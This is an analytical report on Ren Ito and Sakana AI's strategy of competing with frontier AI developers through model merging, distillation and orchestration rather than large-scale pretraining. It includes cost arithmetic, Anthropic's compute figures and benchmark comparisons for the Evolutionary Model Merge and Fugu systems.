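# Ren Ito on how Sakana AI competes with frontier AI developers

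## Ren Ito, Sakana AI and the cost of building the largest models

Ren Ito is a Japanese entrepreneur and former diplomat. In July 2023 he founded Sakana AI, an artificial intelligence company in Tokyo, with two researchers, David Ha and Llion Jones. Its rivals include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general AI models. Sakana AI has far less money and computing power than they do, but Ito argues that it can compete by working differently. Whether he is right depends a good deal on how developers build large models and how much that costs.

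### From the foreign ministry to a start-up

Ito graduated in law from the University of Tokyo in 2001 and joined Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs the same year. He spent 15 years as a diplomat, according to *Commissioner — Ren Ito*, his profile as a member of an AI commission at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. He worked on the alliance with the United States, took part in negotiating the EU–Japan trade agreement and represented Japan on the board of the World Bank. A conference biography, Les Rencontres Économiques' *Ren ITO*, matches that account. *Can Tokyo be a global hub for AI development?* (2025), an interview from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, includes a profile that lists 11 years at the World Bank. That figure is hard to reconcile with the profile's own dates, which leave 14 years for his whole time in government, including his studies for two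 American degrees.

In 2015 he moved to Mercari, a Japanese company that runs a marketplace app. He led its expansion abroad, headed Mercari Europe and helped take the company public. In 2022 he became chief operating officer of Stability AI, a British developer of image-generating models, and a year later he left to start Sakana AI, where he was also chief operating officer at first. GMO Internet, a Japanese cloud provider, still gave him that title in a 2025 press release, but Sakana AI lists him as chairman in its current company profile. He and Ha are the company's two official representatives. Ito also sits on Japan's Growth Strategy Council, which advises the prime minister on AI and semiconductors.

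Ha, the chief executive, led Google Brain's research team in Tokyo. Before that he traded derivatives and ran interest-rate trading at Goldman Sachs in Japan. Jones, the chief technology officer, was one of eight people who wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the Transformer, the design modern language models are based on.

Ito told JST that the founders keep the search for a completely new way of making AI models separate from the work of solving practical problems with AI. They divide the roles and keep a balance, he said. He thinks forcing the two together is a common mistake. In his view, a lab that looks only at applications may kill off its best research, but a lab with no good applications will disappoint everyone. He did not say who does what, but the founders' careers suggest that Ha and Jones focus on research while Ito works more closely with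 customers and governments.

Jones is also the in-house sceptic. When Sakana AI (2026) announced a new research group in September, it recounted a recent public debate in which he questioned whether a bigger Transformer, with more data and computing power, is enough to reach human-level general intelligence. Ha wants to keep the research team small and "niche" while the company expands the arm that helps Japanese businesses and public bodies use AI, according to The Standard's *Top Japan start up Sakana AI touts nature inspired tech*.

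*Sakana* is the Japanese word for fish. Ha explained the choice at a symposium in Tokyo on October 26, 2026, saying that intelligence lies in the school and not in any single fish, according to the company's write-up (Sakana AI, 2026). He also said that a Japanese company with limited resources should not copy the others, and that he wanted it to be a red fish swimming in a slightly different direction from the school.

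Ha tells a story to illustrate his view that intelligence comes from constraint. About ten years ago, he asked an AI system to design a two-legged robot that could walk, with limits on its body size and energy use. The system designed a small robot that walked like an insect. When he removed the limits, it designed a giant with no brain that reached the goal by falling towards it. The story is weak evidence about the economics of AI, but it shows how the founders think about having fewer resources than their rivals.

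The company's main research results so far are these:

- Early 2024: Evolutionary Model Merge, a method that combines existing AI models into new ones.
- 2024: The AI Scientist, a system that automates machine-learning research from the first idea to the written paper, and the subject of an article in *Nature* in 2026.
- 2025: Continuous Thought Machines, a neural network design with its inspiration in the brain, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code.
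- 2025: ALE-Agent, which came first in a programming contest with 804 human participants, by the account in Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*.
- 2026: Digital Red Queen, a project with MIT in which language models write programs that fight one another inside the computer game Core War.
- June 2026: Fugu, a language model that hands out parts of a task to other models and combines their work. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* traces the method to two research papers from the same year, Trinity and the Conductor.

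None of these required the company to train a large language model from scratch, which accounts for most of the cost.

### How developers build a model, and why they build big

A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them many times, and produces a prediction. Training sets the numbers it multiplies by, which are called weights or parameters. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. Current models have billions, and the largest have far more.

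Training has two main stages. The first and most expensive is pretraining, in which the model goes through an enormous amount of text and predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). After each batch of predictions, the training program measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. By the end, the model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, but it still only continues text. In post-training, developers train it further on worked examples and scored tasks so that it follows instructions, holds a conversation, uses tools or handles a particular language well.

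A developer can keep a model's weights private or publish them. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and so can build on it instead of pretraining their own from scratch.

Sakana AI's newest model is an example of this. *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026), published on November 25, presents a model with 30 billion parameters. The chipmaker Nvidia did the original pretraining and released the result as an open model, Nemotron 3 Nano. Sakana AI pretrained that model further and then did all the post-training itself, with an emphasis on everyday conversation, web research and long documents.

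It then used 25 tests to compare Namazu Small with two models that Nvidia had post-trained, the Nemotron of the same size and a larger one with 120 billion parameters. Namazu Small had the best average of the three, but the company chose the tests, and they lean towards the skills it had trained for. The model was strongest at web research and at answering from long documents. The company reported no large gain on questions that the model had to answer from memory. This is roughly what one would expect, since a model picks up most of its factual knowledge in pretraining. A small lab can improve somebody else's model a lot, but it is harder to add knowledge than to improve skills such as web research.

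Scaling, which means giving a model more parameters, data and computing power, became the standard way to improve models mostly because it worked. In remarks published by METI, Japan's economy ministry, a commentator at a results meeting for a government programme recalled the dramatic gains in accuracy that Transformers had shown as their parameter counts rose. The same commentator thought the next era would need a better balance between size, data and cost. The improvement also follows a fairly smooth curve. Each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the model's prediction error by about the same percentage, so a developer can train a few small models, draw the curve and estimate how good a big one will be before paying for it. Few research ideas are this predictable, and the predictability makes very large sums easier to justify to investors.

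The bill, unfortunately, rises much faster than the quality. A common rule of thumb for the amount of computation in a pretraining run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. A bigger model also needs more text to make good use of its size, so N and D tend to grow together. Double both and the run costs four times as much. Multiply both by ten and it costs a hundred times as much, in return for two more steps along a curve on which every step brings a smaller absolute gain than the one before.

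### What the gap looks like in 2026

Anthropic gave the public an unusually detailed look at these costs on October 26, 2026, when it published the prospectus for its stock market listing. Computing is the company's largest operating expense, and it came to $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) in Fortune. The total for the first half of the year was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), which implies that the bill rose by about two thirds from the first quarter to the second.

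The commitments for later years are larger still. Forlini put them at between $542 billion and $567 billion. Of this, $417 billion is for contracts that start in 2026 or 2027 and run for one to twenty years, and the rest is for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted roughly $800 billion. The totals may differ because they include different commitments. Forlini also described deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion and data-centre leases worth $125.2 billion. If Forlini's total excludes these, adding them brings it close to Mowshowitz's figure.

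These amounts overstate what it costs to train a model, because they include the computing power Anthropic uses to serve its customers. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion from those customers in the same quarter, a little over two dollars for each dollar it spent on computing, so a rival cannot simply wait for it to run out of money.

Sakana AI started small, with ten people in April 2024, when The Japan Times reported on the nine-month-old company. It has grown since, but its public profile gives no headcount. In early 2024 it still called itself "GPU Poor" in *We received a supercomputing grant from the Japanese government*. GPUs are the type of chip on which developers train models. The grant gave seven institutions several months on a supercomputing cluster. It was part of GENIAC, a programme through which the Japanese state helps developers obtain computing power and pays part of the cost.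 GENIAC is now in its fourth round, with 16 new projects, according to METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026). Namazu Small draws on research that the programme supported.

Sakana AI also rents computing power. In 2025 GMO Internet announced that Sakana AI would use GMO's cloud service, which runs on Nvidia H200 chips. In November 2024 that system ranked 37th among the world's supercomputers and sixth in Japan. GMO Internet did not disclose how many chips Sakana AI gets, so outsiders can't compare how many chips the two companies use.

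Sakana AI's most recent funding round raised $200 million, according to EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release* (2026). Anthropic's computing bill for the second quarter works out at about $61 million a day, so the whole round would have covered a little over three days of it. If only a tenth of that bill went on training, the round would have covered about a month of training, leaving nothing for salaries.

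Ha has added a trader's objection to such spending. At the October symposium he described foundation models, the large general models that others build products on, as among the fastest-depreciating financial assets in human history. A developer pays for a training run, and within months somebody releases a better model. Anthropic can absorb that loss, but a single failed run could be fatal for a company of Sakana AI's size, which is a stronger reason for caution than any lesson from nature. In its funding announcement, Sakana AI also questioned whether record spending on computing is the right approach for Japan, which has limited resources.

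Even so, the company has decided to do some pretraining of its own. At the same symposium, its chief scientist, Takuya Akiba, announced a family of language models provisionally named Sawara. According to EconoTimes, pretraining of the small version will begin in December 2026, its weights will be released in spring 2027 if all goes well, and a larger version will follow. The small version is for organisations that want to run a model on their own machines. Ha counts pretraining as one of three things Japan needs to have AI under its own control. The other two are post-training, to fit a model to Japanese values, and orchestration, in which one model divides a task among several others and combines their answers.

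Much of that work starts from models that others paid to pretrain, and Sawara Small will not change the order of magnitude of the company's budget. What can a lab do if it cannot pay for the largest training runs?

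## What Ito has said about the strategy and its risks

Ito argues that a lab like Sakana AI should leave the largest models to others and work on methods that the rest of the field will want a little later. He has made parts of this case to different audiences. He gave a talk in London on March 12, 2024, and the host, the Daiwa Anglo-Japanese Foundation, published his slides with a short summary, *Generative AI and the creation of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). Later that year he spoke at a research forum run by the telecoms company NTT. His interview with JST about how Tokyo can attract AI researchers came out in English on March 7, 2025, but he probably gave it in late 2024, since he talks about 2025 as the year ahead.

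On February 13, 2025, Ito sent recorded testimony to a METI subcommittee that was discussing start-up policy. METI's minutes, *第６回 産業構造審議会 イノベーション・環境分科会 イノベーション小委員会 議事録* (2025), are in Japanese. The testimony is partly a sales pitch, because the ministry was already subsidising his company's computing power and he asked the state to become a customer as well.

### Against "bigger the better"

In *Generative AI and the Creation of Large Language Models*, the slides for his London talk, Ito declared the end of "bigger the better" because progress was diminishing, training was expensive and hard to sustain, and flexibility was a problem. The slides give these reasons only as headings, without figures. According to the Daiwa Anglo-Japanese Foundation, he concluded that AI companies gain an advantage more from customising models to fit their users' purposes than from the models' size or sophistication.

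This has held up poorly as a forecast of what customers would pay for. Anthropic, which sells access to general models, takes in billions of dollars a quarter. Many customers evidently want the best general model they can get, which they then adapt with instructions and their own documents.

His argument about cost is stronger. According to NTT's *Next-Generation AI* (2024), he told the forum that some companies can build a model from scratch 20 to 30% more efficiently than OpenAI, but that Sakana AI was aiming for 99.999%. If a rival spends a hundred times as much, a saving of 30% makes almost no difference. A large enough saving requires a different kind of work, which for Ito meant starting from models that other people had already trained.

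Ito gave Evolutionary Model Merge as an example. By his account, the company made 10,000 combinations of existing models, kept the best ten, used those to make 1,000 more, and repeated the process for 999 generations. This took 24 hours and cost $24, and the resulting model performed about as well as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT.

These figures are hard to take literally. They imply about a million models in a day, or nearly 12 a second, on computing power that cost a dollar an hour. A language model of useful size can hardly answer one test question that fast. Ito was probably simplifying for a general audience. The $24 also excludes what other developers spent on pretraining the original models.

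Ito told the METI subcommittee that Sakana AI had shown the limits of "bigger the better" by merging small models and by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. But distillation needs a large model to imitate, and merging needs models that somebody has already pretrained. At most, these methods can show that a small lab doesn't have to pay for large-scale training itself if someone else has paid for it.

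### Different, but not too different

Ito told METI that Sakana AI made clear to recruits from the first day that it wanted technology distinctive enough to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic on equal terms, rather than the best language model for Japanese. A company specializing in Japanese might find its first customers more easily, but its market would be small, and the frontier developers' models also handle Japanese.

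Ito told JST that the company's technology should be "different but not too different". He calls this "vision management", in which the founders work out what everyone else is doing and start on something else slightly earlier. He wants to be six months ahead, not three years. In his testimony he used a similar phrase, half a step ahead of the current trend.

The reason Ito gave is that the vision has to be "weird" enough to stand apart from OpenAI's, but not so weird that nobody takes an interest. A lab that is three years early also has to pay salaries for three years before anybody wants the result, though Ito did not mention this financial reason.

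However, six months is a short lead. A frontier developer can read the paper, repeat the experiment with far more computing power and overtake the lab that had the idea. The rule therefore works only if the lab keeps finding new ideas, and it doesn't include a way to keep the lead on earlier ones.

Ito also told JST that his company had begun research on reasoning and agents earlier than anyone else. Agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. Ito's claim is too strong, because other researchers published work on both subjects in 2022, before Sakana AI existed. In January of that year, Google researchers published a paper on chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Later that year, researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct, an early design for agents that use tools. Sakana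 AI has a better claim to have been early in using agents to automate a whole research project, as it did in The AI Scientist.

Not all of the company follows the six-month rule. When Sakana AI announced its new research group in September 2026, it said it wanted to protect long-term, speculative research into other routes to intelligence. Jones's doubts about the Transformer are part of that effort, which could easily take longer than three years.

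### Recruiting outside Silicon Valley

Ito called recruiting both the company's most important resource and its greatest challenge. When the company started, foreign investors asked whether it could find people in Japan at all. He told METI that by February 2025 about half of its engineers were Japanese and half came from abroad, including some who had moved from OpenAI in the United States and Google DeepMind in Britain.

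Ito compares Silicon Valley with everywhere else, whereas most people compare Japan with the rest of the world. He roughly estimates that Silicon Valley has 70% of AI talent and that a handful of other cities have 10% each. He pointed to Google DeepMind in London, Mistral in Paris and Cohere in Toronto, and argued that Tokyo could be another centre. Some researchers would rather live outside Silicon Valley, but they will move only for a company with interesting problems. This is another reason he doesn't want to work only on the Japanese language or on problems specific to Japan.

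The argument especially suits a small company. When Sakana AI started, it needed only a few dozen researchers who wanted to live in Tokyo. Ito also counts on well-known researchers to attract others. He told JST that Jones is in Japan and "the second and third Llion Joneses are coming". This is risky, because a company that recruits through a few famous people can lose much of its appeal if they leave.

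Ito believes that vision alone does not persuade engineers and that the company also has to show results. He has sometimes overstated those results. At the NTT forum in 2024, he described the AI Scientist paper as the first by an AI that *Nature* had accepted. Sakana AI's (2025) slide for the METI hearing a few months later cited only a feature about the system that *Nature* ran in August 2024. The journal did not publish the research article until 2026. NTT may have introduced the mistake when it edited or translated his remarks.

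### World-class technology, Japanese customers

Ito wants Sakana AI's technology to meet a world standard and to be used first in Japan, on Japanese social problems and with Japanese companies. He described the aim to JST as "a company with world-class technology that just happens to be in Japan". He gives less weight to "homegrown AI", which people in Japan often defend on security grounds. He cares most about whether people in the country can develop AI, and he thinks world-class companies that choose to work there will help build that ability.

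Sakana AI is a deep-technology company, meaning that its products depend on long scientific or engineering research. Ito told a METI hearing that such companies cannot expect to find private customers overnight. His colleague Taniguchi said at the same hearing that Sakana AI had not yet started doing business and was mainly publishing research.

Ito therefore asked the government to be the first user. He wanted it to support a technology through its purchases, from basic research through trials to regular use. He suggested doing this in the industries that ministries oversee and in defence, where he said the company was already very active. He had made a similar point to JST. Having looked at other governments, he thought they achieve more by using AI themselves than through subsidies, events or tax changes. His example was the Netherlands, which uses AI in visa screening. He argued that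 if the government uses AI, the public will see that AI can be trusted and will learn to use it too.

Ito raised the same question about local government at the first meeting of Tokyo's AI council on December 5, 2024. He said he wanted to discuss how a local authority could adopt AI in earnest and feel the results, according to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *第１回東京都 AI 戦略会議* (2024).

Ito's argument that governments should be early customers is reasonable, since a trial in a ministry can show other buyers that a product works, but it also serves his own interests. A government that buys early risks getting a product that disappoints, and Ito did not say how officials should choose between suppliers or when to stop.

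### Giving away the research

Ito calls Sakana AI an open-source company and describes open source as "a world of give and take". The company built Evolutionary Model Merge and The AI Scientist from parts others had created, so it publishes its own work in return. He wants other developers to feel they gain something when Sakana AI uses what they release.

When a member of the METI subcommittee asked about intellectual property, Taniguchi said the company would generally publish basic research, but that work for particular industries and clients might produce things it should not publish.

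Sakana AI builds on other developers' models, so it also depends on those developers continuing to release them. It would have less to build on if the best open-weight models fell far behind the private ones, or if their developers changed the licence terms. Ito does not raise this risk. The company's decision to pretrain the Sawara models reduces it somewhat, although Ha, in explaining that decision, spoke mainly about Japan's ability to make the technology itself.

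The decision also departs from Ito's argument at NTT against starting from zero, and he seems to have taken part in an earlier shift in that direction. In Sakana AI's *From Japan, Products the World Will Use*, the head of product development recalls that Ito approached him about making model development part of the company's own business, at about the time staff began planning products in the summer of 2025. Ito has since joined a government working group on AI and semiconductors, but the minutes of its first meeting, the Cabinet Office's *第 1 回ＡＩ・半導体ワーキンググループ 議事要旨* (2026), do not name the speakers.

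### One breakthrough out of ten

Ito accepts that any single approach may fail, so he takes a portfolio approach. The founders keep asking which field will come next. He told JST that if they see ten promising areas, they bring in one expert for each and hope for a breakthrough in one of them.

The arithmetic is attractive. Suppose each area has a 10% chance of a breakthrough and the chances are independent. The chance of at least one is then

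1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If Sakana AI has a 5% chance of success in each of ten research areas, its chance of succeeding in at least one is about 40%. Ten small research projects also cost far less than one large training run, and the company can survive if nine of them fail.

The chances are probably not independent, though, because the same three founders choose all the areas and share a view of where AI is going. If that view is wrong, many projects could fail together. Relying on one expert per area is also risky, because a competitor may have a whole team on the same problem and a single resignation could end the project. Ito's six-month rule adds to the difficulty by steering the company towards ideas that others are about to have.

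In London Ito compared generative AI with earlier waves of computing. His slide listed Office as the application for personal computers, services such as Google and Facebook for smartphones, and three question marks for generative AI. He told JST that if nobody found good uses for the technology, disappointment would spread through the whole AI industry, which is one reason he wants a balance between research and applications.

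These are all risks to the company or to the field. In the talks, the interview and the testimony, Ito does not discuss the dangers that AI itself might pose, such as criminal misuse or systems people cannot control. He came closest in London, where he showed a slide contrasting innovation with "preserving state and individual security". The Daiwa Anglo-Japanese Foundation also wrote that customised models would be safer, but did not explain why.

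At the NTT forum, Ito treated hallucination, in which a model makes up facts, as an engineering problem. His solution was to generate many answers and pick from the middle of the range. That works if errors are scattered, but not if most answers contain the same mistake.

This is a gap in his case for government as first user, because a faulty system in defence or visa screening can seriously harm people who never chose to use it. He may have more to say about it now, since in 2026 he joined the UN agency's AI commission, whose subjects include trust and governance. The announcement of his appointment (Sakana AI, 2026) does not include his views on either subject.

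### Did scaling slow down?

Ito told JST that the gains from adding data and computing power had begun to slow around the middle of the year (from context, 2024). He said the trend had shifted towards letting models interact to improve their reasoning, and predicted that 2025 would bring "the era of 'agents'".

Ito was right about reasoning and agents. Reasoning was already a trend when he spoke, since OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Agents were more of a forecast, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both released agents that could write and test software. His description differs slightly from how o1 works. He spoke of models conversing with one another, but o1 is a single model that OpenAI trained to work through a long series of steps before answering.

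Ito's claim about a slowdown is more doubtful. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, supported it in November 2024, when he told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. But Ito had already put "diminishing marginal progress" on a slide in March 2024, a few months before the date he later gave for the slowdown. He seems to have held the view before he found the evidence for it.

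In October 2026, Sakana AI announced a plan to pretrain the Sawara models, which suggests that the company still expects some benefit from pretraining. The plan doesn't show whether the gains from pretraining had slowed, since a company or a country may want its own model for other reasons.

A fair test of Ito's claim would compare how fast developers' models improved at predicting text before and after the middle of 2024. Slower improvement after that point would support the claim.

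Even a faster improvement might not come from a larger model and more computing power. Developers can also lower the prediction error with a better design, cleaner data or a better training procedure. To separate these causes, a developer would have to compare models trained with the old and new methods on the same amount of computing power.

Greater scale alone would be unlikely to produce a sharp acceleration. Suppose a developer uses four times as much computing power each year and wants the error to fall three times as fast without better methods. On the scaling curve, it would need to fit three years' growth in computing power into each year. That is a 64-fold increase (4³) every year, which no developer could sustain for long.

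If progress did speed up that much, better methods would probably be a large part of the reason, which would fit Ito's belief that ideas can matter more than size. It would be less encouraging for Sakana AI, because OpenAI has both the ideas and the computing power to test them at full scale.

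## What experiments show about merging, shrinking and coordinating models

Merging, distillation and orchestration let Sakana AI get results without pretraining a large model. Published experiments show roughly how much each method adds and how much of the work other developers had already done.

### Merging

The simplest way to merge two models with the same design is to average them, weight by weight:

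new = α·A + (1−α)·B

Here A and B are the values of the same weight in the two models, and α is A's share of the merged value. If the weight is 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, then α = 0.7 gives 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. A program does this for every weight, with no training. The two models normally have to descend from the same pretrained model, because otherwise weights in matching positions will have unrelated functions.

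Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, used a refined version of this. They measured how far each model's weights had moved from those of Mistral 7B, the models' common ancestor. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the ancestor, 0.58 in a Japanese model and 0.47 in a mathematics model. The changes are +0.08 and −0.03, which would partly cancel if added. The method first drops the smallest changes. Then, for each weight, it finds whether the increases or the decreases are larger in total and discards the others, so here it keeps only the +0.08.

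Two settings for each source model control how strongly its changes count and what fraction of them survive. With three source models that makes six numbers, and people usually choose them by intuition. Akiba and colleagues searched for them instead:

1. The program draws nine sets of six numbers around a starting guess.
2. It builds a merged model from each set and scores it on 1,069 mathematics problems in Japanese.
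3. It moves the guess towards the best-scoring sets, adjusts how widely it varies the numbers, and draws nine more.
4. After 1,000 candidates it keeps the best one.

They also tried merging models by rearranging their layers without changing the weights. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which passes its result to the next. The program took two models with 32 layers each, listed all 64 layers three times, and decided whether to use or skip the layer in each of the 192 places. It also tuned how much to scale the signal between layers that weren't adjacent in the original models. This search went through 12,800 candidates, and both searches covered far fewer than the million or so models in Ito's account.

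The final test used 250 other problems. An answer counted only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

| Model | Parameters | Japanese mathematics (% correct) | General Japanese (average score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (source, Japanese) | 7 billion | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath (source, mathematics) | 7 billion | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel (source, mathematics) | 7 billion | 30.0 | 56.5 |
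| Merged by mixing weights | 7 billion | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Merged by both methods | 10 billion | 55.2 | 66.2 |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 18.0 | 64.5 |
| Japanese StableLM | 70 billion | 17.2 | 68.3 |
| Swallow | 70 billion | 13.6 | 71.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | undisclosed | 50.4 | – |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 78.8 | – |

Ito's comparison with GPT-3.5 therefore holds on this one test. The comparison with the 70-billion-parameter models is somewhat tilted in the merged model's favor, because those were general models and two of the models used to make it specialized in mathematics. On general Japanese, Swallow was still slightly ahead, but coming within a point of a model ten times the size was a good result in 2024. All of these models are now out of date.

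The search improved the results. When the researchers merged the same three models with standard settings, the best score was 35.2. They also trained each source model on the 1,069 problems in the ordinary way. The best of these scored 43.2, but the training made it worse at general Japanese.

The quality of the source models mattered at least as much. When the researchers repeated the experiment with two 13-billion-parameter models, the best merged model scored only 34.0, which they attributed to weaker source models. Good source models also take a lot of computing to train. After Mistral's pretraining, the Japanese source model had gone through another 100 billion tokens of training, which the researchers estimated at more than 10,000 GPU-hours. By merging existing models, Sakana AI avoided doing any of this training itself. The merged models also inherited the source models' flaws and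 sometimes gave incoherent answers.

Other developers have added evolutionary merging to two widely used open-source packages, and researchers have applied it to image generators. Sakana AI later developed CycleQD, which uses evolution to produce a population of merged models with different skills. However, according to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, Bayesian optimisation gives competitive results with far fewer trials than evolution. This method uses the results so far to predict which settings to try next. It does especially well when the search only has to set mixing proportions, which is close to what Akiba and colleagues did in their main experiment.

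### Shrinking

Distillation mainly saves money after training, because a small model is cheaper to run and fits on a phone. But a very small student model imitates a very large teacher badly. *TAID* (Shing, Misaki and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving the student an easier target, which starts near the student's own predictions and moves towards the teacher's as the student improves.

Suppose only two words could come next, and the student gives the right one a 20% chance while the teacher gives it 90%. Halfway through the process, the target is 60%. (It isn't 55%, because the method averages the scores behind the probabilities and not the probabilities themselves.)

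Sakana AI used TAID to make TinySwallow-1.5B, a Japanese model with 1.5 billion parameters. By the company's account, it was the best of its size when it came out in early 2025, and it could hold a conversation on a phone without an internet connection. The teacher was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the student began as a smaller Qwen model. TAID needs the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which companies that sell access to private models generally don't share, so in practice the teacher has to be an open-weight model.

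### Coordinating

Merging also requires access to the models' weights, because it averages them. Sakana Fugu instead sends other models text and gets text back, as a customer would, so it can use private models as well as open ones.

The two papers behind Fugu went online in December 2025, ahead of a conference in 2026. In *TRINITY*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a small coordinator to choose which model should act next and whether it should plan, do the work or check it. Their system could make plans that involved tools but could not carry them out. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to split up a problem and write instructions for larger models.

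The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two products. The ordinary Fugu builds on Trinity but drops the roles and only picks a model. A small language model reads the request, and an added component turns its internal state into a score for each available model. The small model doesn't write anything, so it adds little delay. Fugu can choose again at each turn of a long task. In some command-line tasks, it used GPT-5.5 for most of the work and switched to Claude Opus 4.8 for difficult debugging.

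To train Fugu, the team ran every available model several times on questions with known answers. They turned each model's average score into a target share:

share of model j ∝ exp(score of j / τ)

The constant τ sets how strongly Fugu should favour the best model. If three models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and τ is 0.3, their shares are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The team then used an evolutionary search to adjust Fugu on complete coding tasks, because some models that reason well use tools and files poorly.

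Fugu Ultra builds on the Conductor and takes more time. It writes a plan of up to five steps, each with an instruction, a model to carry it out and a list of the earlier results that this model may see. Models can't see one another's work within a plan unless the list allows it. The team found that without this rule, later models tended to follow what the first had done, and their contributions were redundant. In training, an unreadable plan earned 0, a readable plan with a wrong answer 0.5 and a correct answer 1.

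The team compared both products with the three best-known models they coordinate. These are seven of the 11 tests:

| Test | Fugu Ultra | Fugu | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 | 54.2 | 58.6 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 74.6 | 70.3 | 78.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 92.0 | 94.3 | 93.6 |
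| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 41.4 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.7 | 60.1 | 53.5 | 58.9 | 56.1 |
| Long Context Reasoning (long documents) | 73.3 | 74.7 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 74.3 |
| MRCRv2 (finding details in long texts) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 87.9 | 84.9 | 94.8 |

Fugu Ultra beat all three single models on seven of the 11 tests, tied the best of them on one and trailed it on three. Its leads ranged from 0.2 to about five points. The ordinary Fugu did well for a system that only picks a model, but it scored ten points below Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. If the scores are comparable, sending every task in that test to Claude would have worked better.

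The scores may not be fully comparable. Most of the single models' scores come from their developers, while Sakana AI tested Fugu itself and deliberately used simple tools on the coding tests. The simple tools could have lowered Fugu's score on SWE-Bench Pro, and differences in set-up could also explain some of its narrow wins.

In another experiment, Fugu Ultra and the three single models worked under the same conditions to improve a training program for a small language model. Each system did three runs of about 14 hours each. Fugu Ultra's average final error was 0.9774, against 0.9781 for the best single model. The gap of 0.0007 is smaller than the spread between runs of the same system, so three runs are too few to show which is better.

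Sakana AI launched Fugu with subscriptions and a pay-as-you-go plan, but the announcement gave no prices. An ordinary Fugu request uses one outside model at a time, so it should cost about as much to serve as a direct request. A Fugu Ultra plan can use five models, and each may take many steps. If each model's work costs as much as one ordinary request, the bill is five times as high. A fairer test of coordination would give a single model the same budget, for instance to make several attempts and a final check. Sakana AI (2026) says it has since added Fugu Max, which considers cost as well as performance when it chooses models.

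There is little independent evidence. The launch announcement quotes satisfied users, but the company chose them from nearly 500 testers. Sakana AI's defence team came fifth in a 2026 open-source intelligence contest, and the company presented this as a sign of what agents built on Fugu could do. But people took part too, so the result can't show how much Fugu contributed.

### If a supplier drops out

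Fugu, like merging and distillation, depends on models that others paid to train. The problem is worse for Fugu because its suppliers are also the companies Ito wants to compete with. They can raise their prices, change their terms or stop selling to Sakana AI. The coordinating model also starts from an existing pretrained model. Sakana AI has trained a version on Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, and reports that it coordinates as well as the earlier version. Sakana AI still needs a base model, but this makes it easier to replace one with another.

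Sakana AI replies that Fugu can send work to other models in its pool if it loses access to any one provider's models. When the company launched Fugu in June 2026, American export controls had just restricted access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Neither was in Fugu's pool, and Sakana AI argued that Fugu Ultra performed at a similar level without them.

This is a good answer if one company withdraws, but a weaker one if a government acts, because Claude, Gemini and GPT all come from American companies and a single export rule could cover all three. Fugu would then have to rely largely on open-weight models, which nobody can take back once a customer has downloaded them. How much worse would Fugu perform?

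Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail private ones. For each open-weight model, he found when a publicly available private model first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

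Other measurements are similar. Epoch AI, a research institute, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. On these figures, a customer cut off from every private model would have to use models about as good as the best of early September. A customer that also refused Chinese models, as a defence ministry might, would be limited to the performance of early June. Most office work could continue with some inconvenience.

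Sakana AI built a test called JFinBench from recent Japanese financial qualification exams. The company reports that open-weight models trail proprietary ones by a wide margin on JFinBench, even though they have nearly caught up on the major benchmarks. The gap matters to Sakana AI because banks and securities firms are among its main customers.

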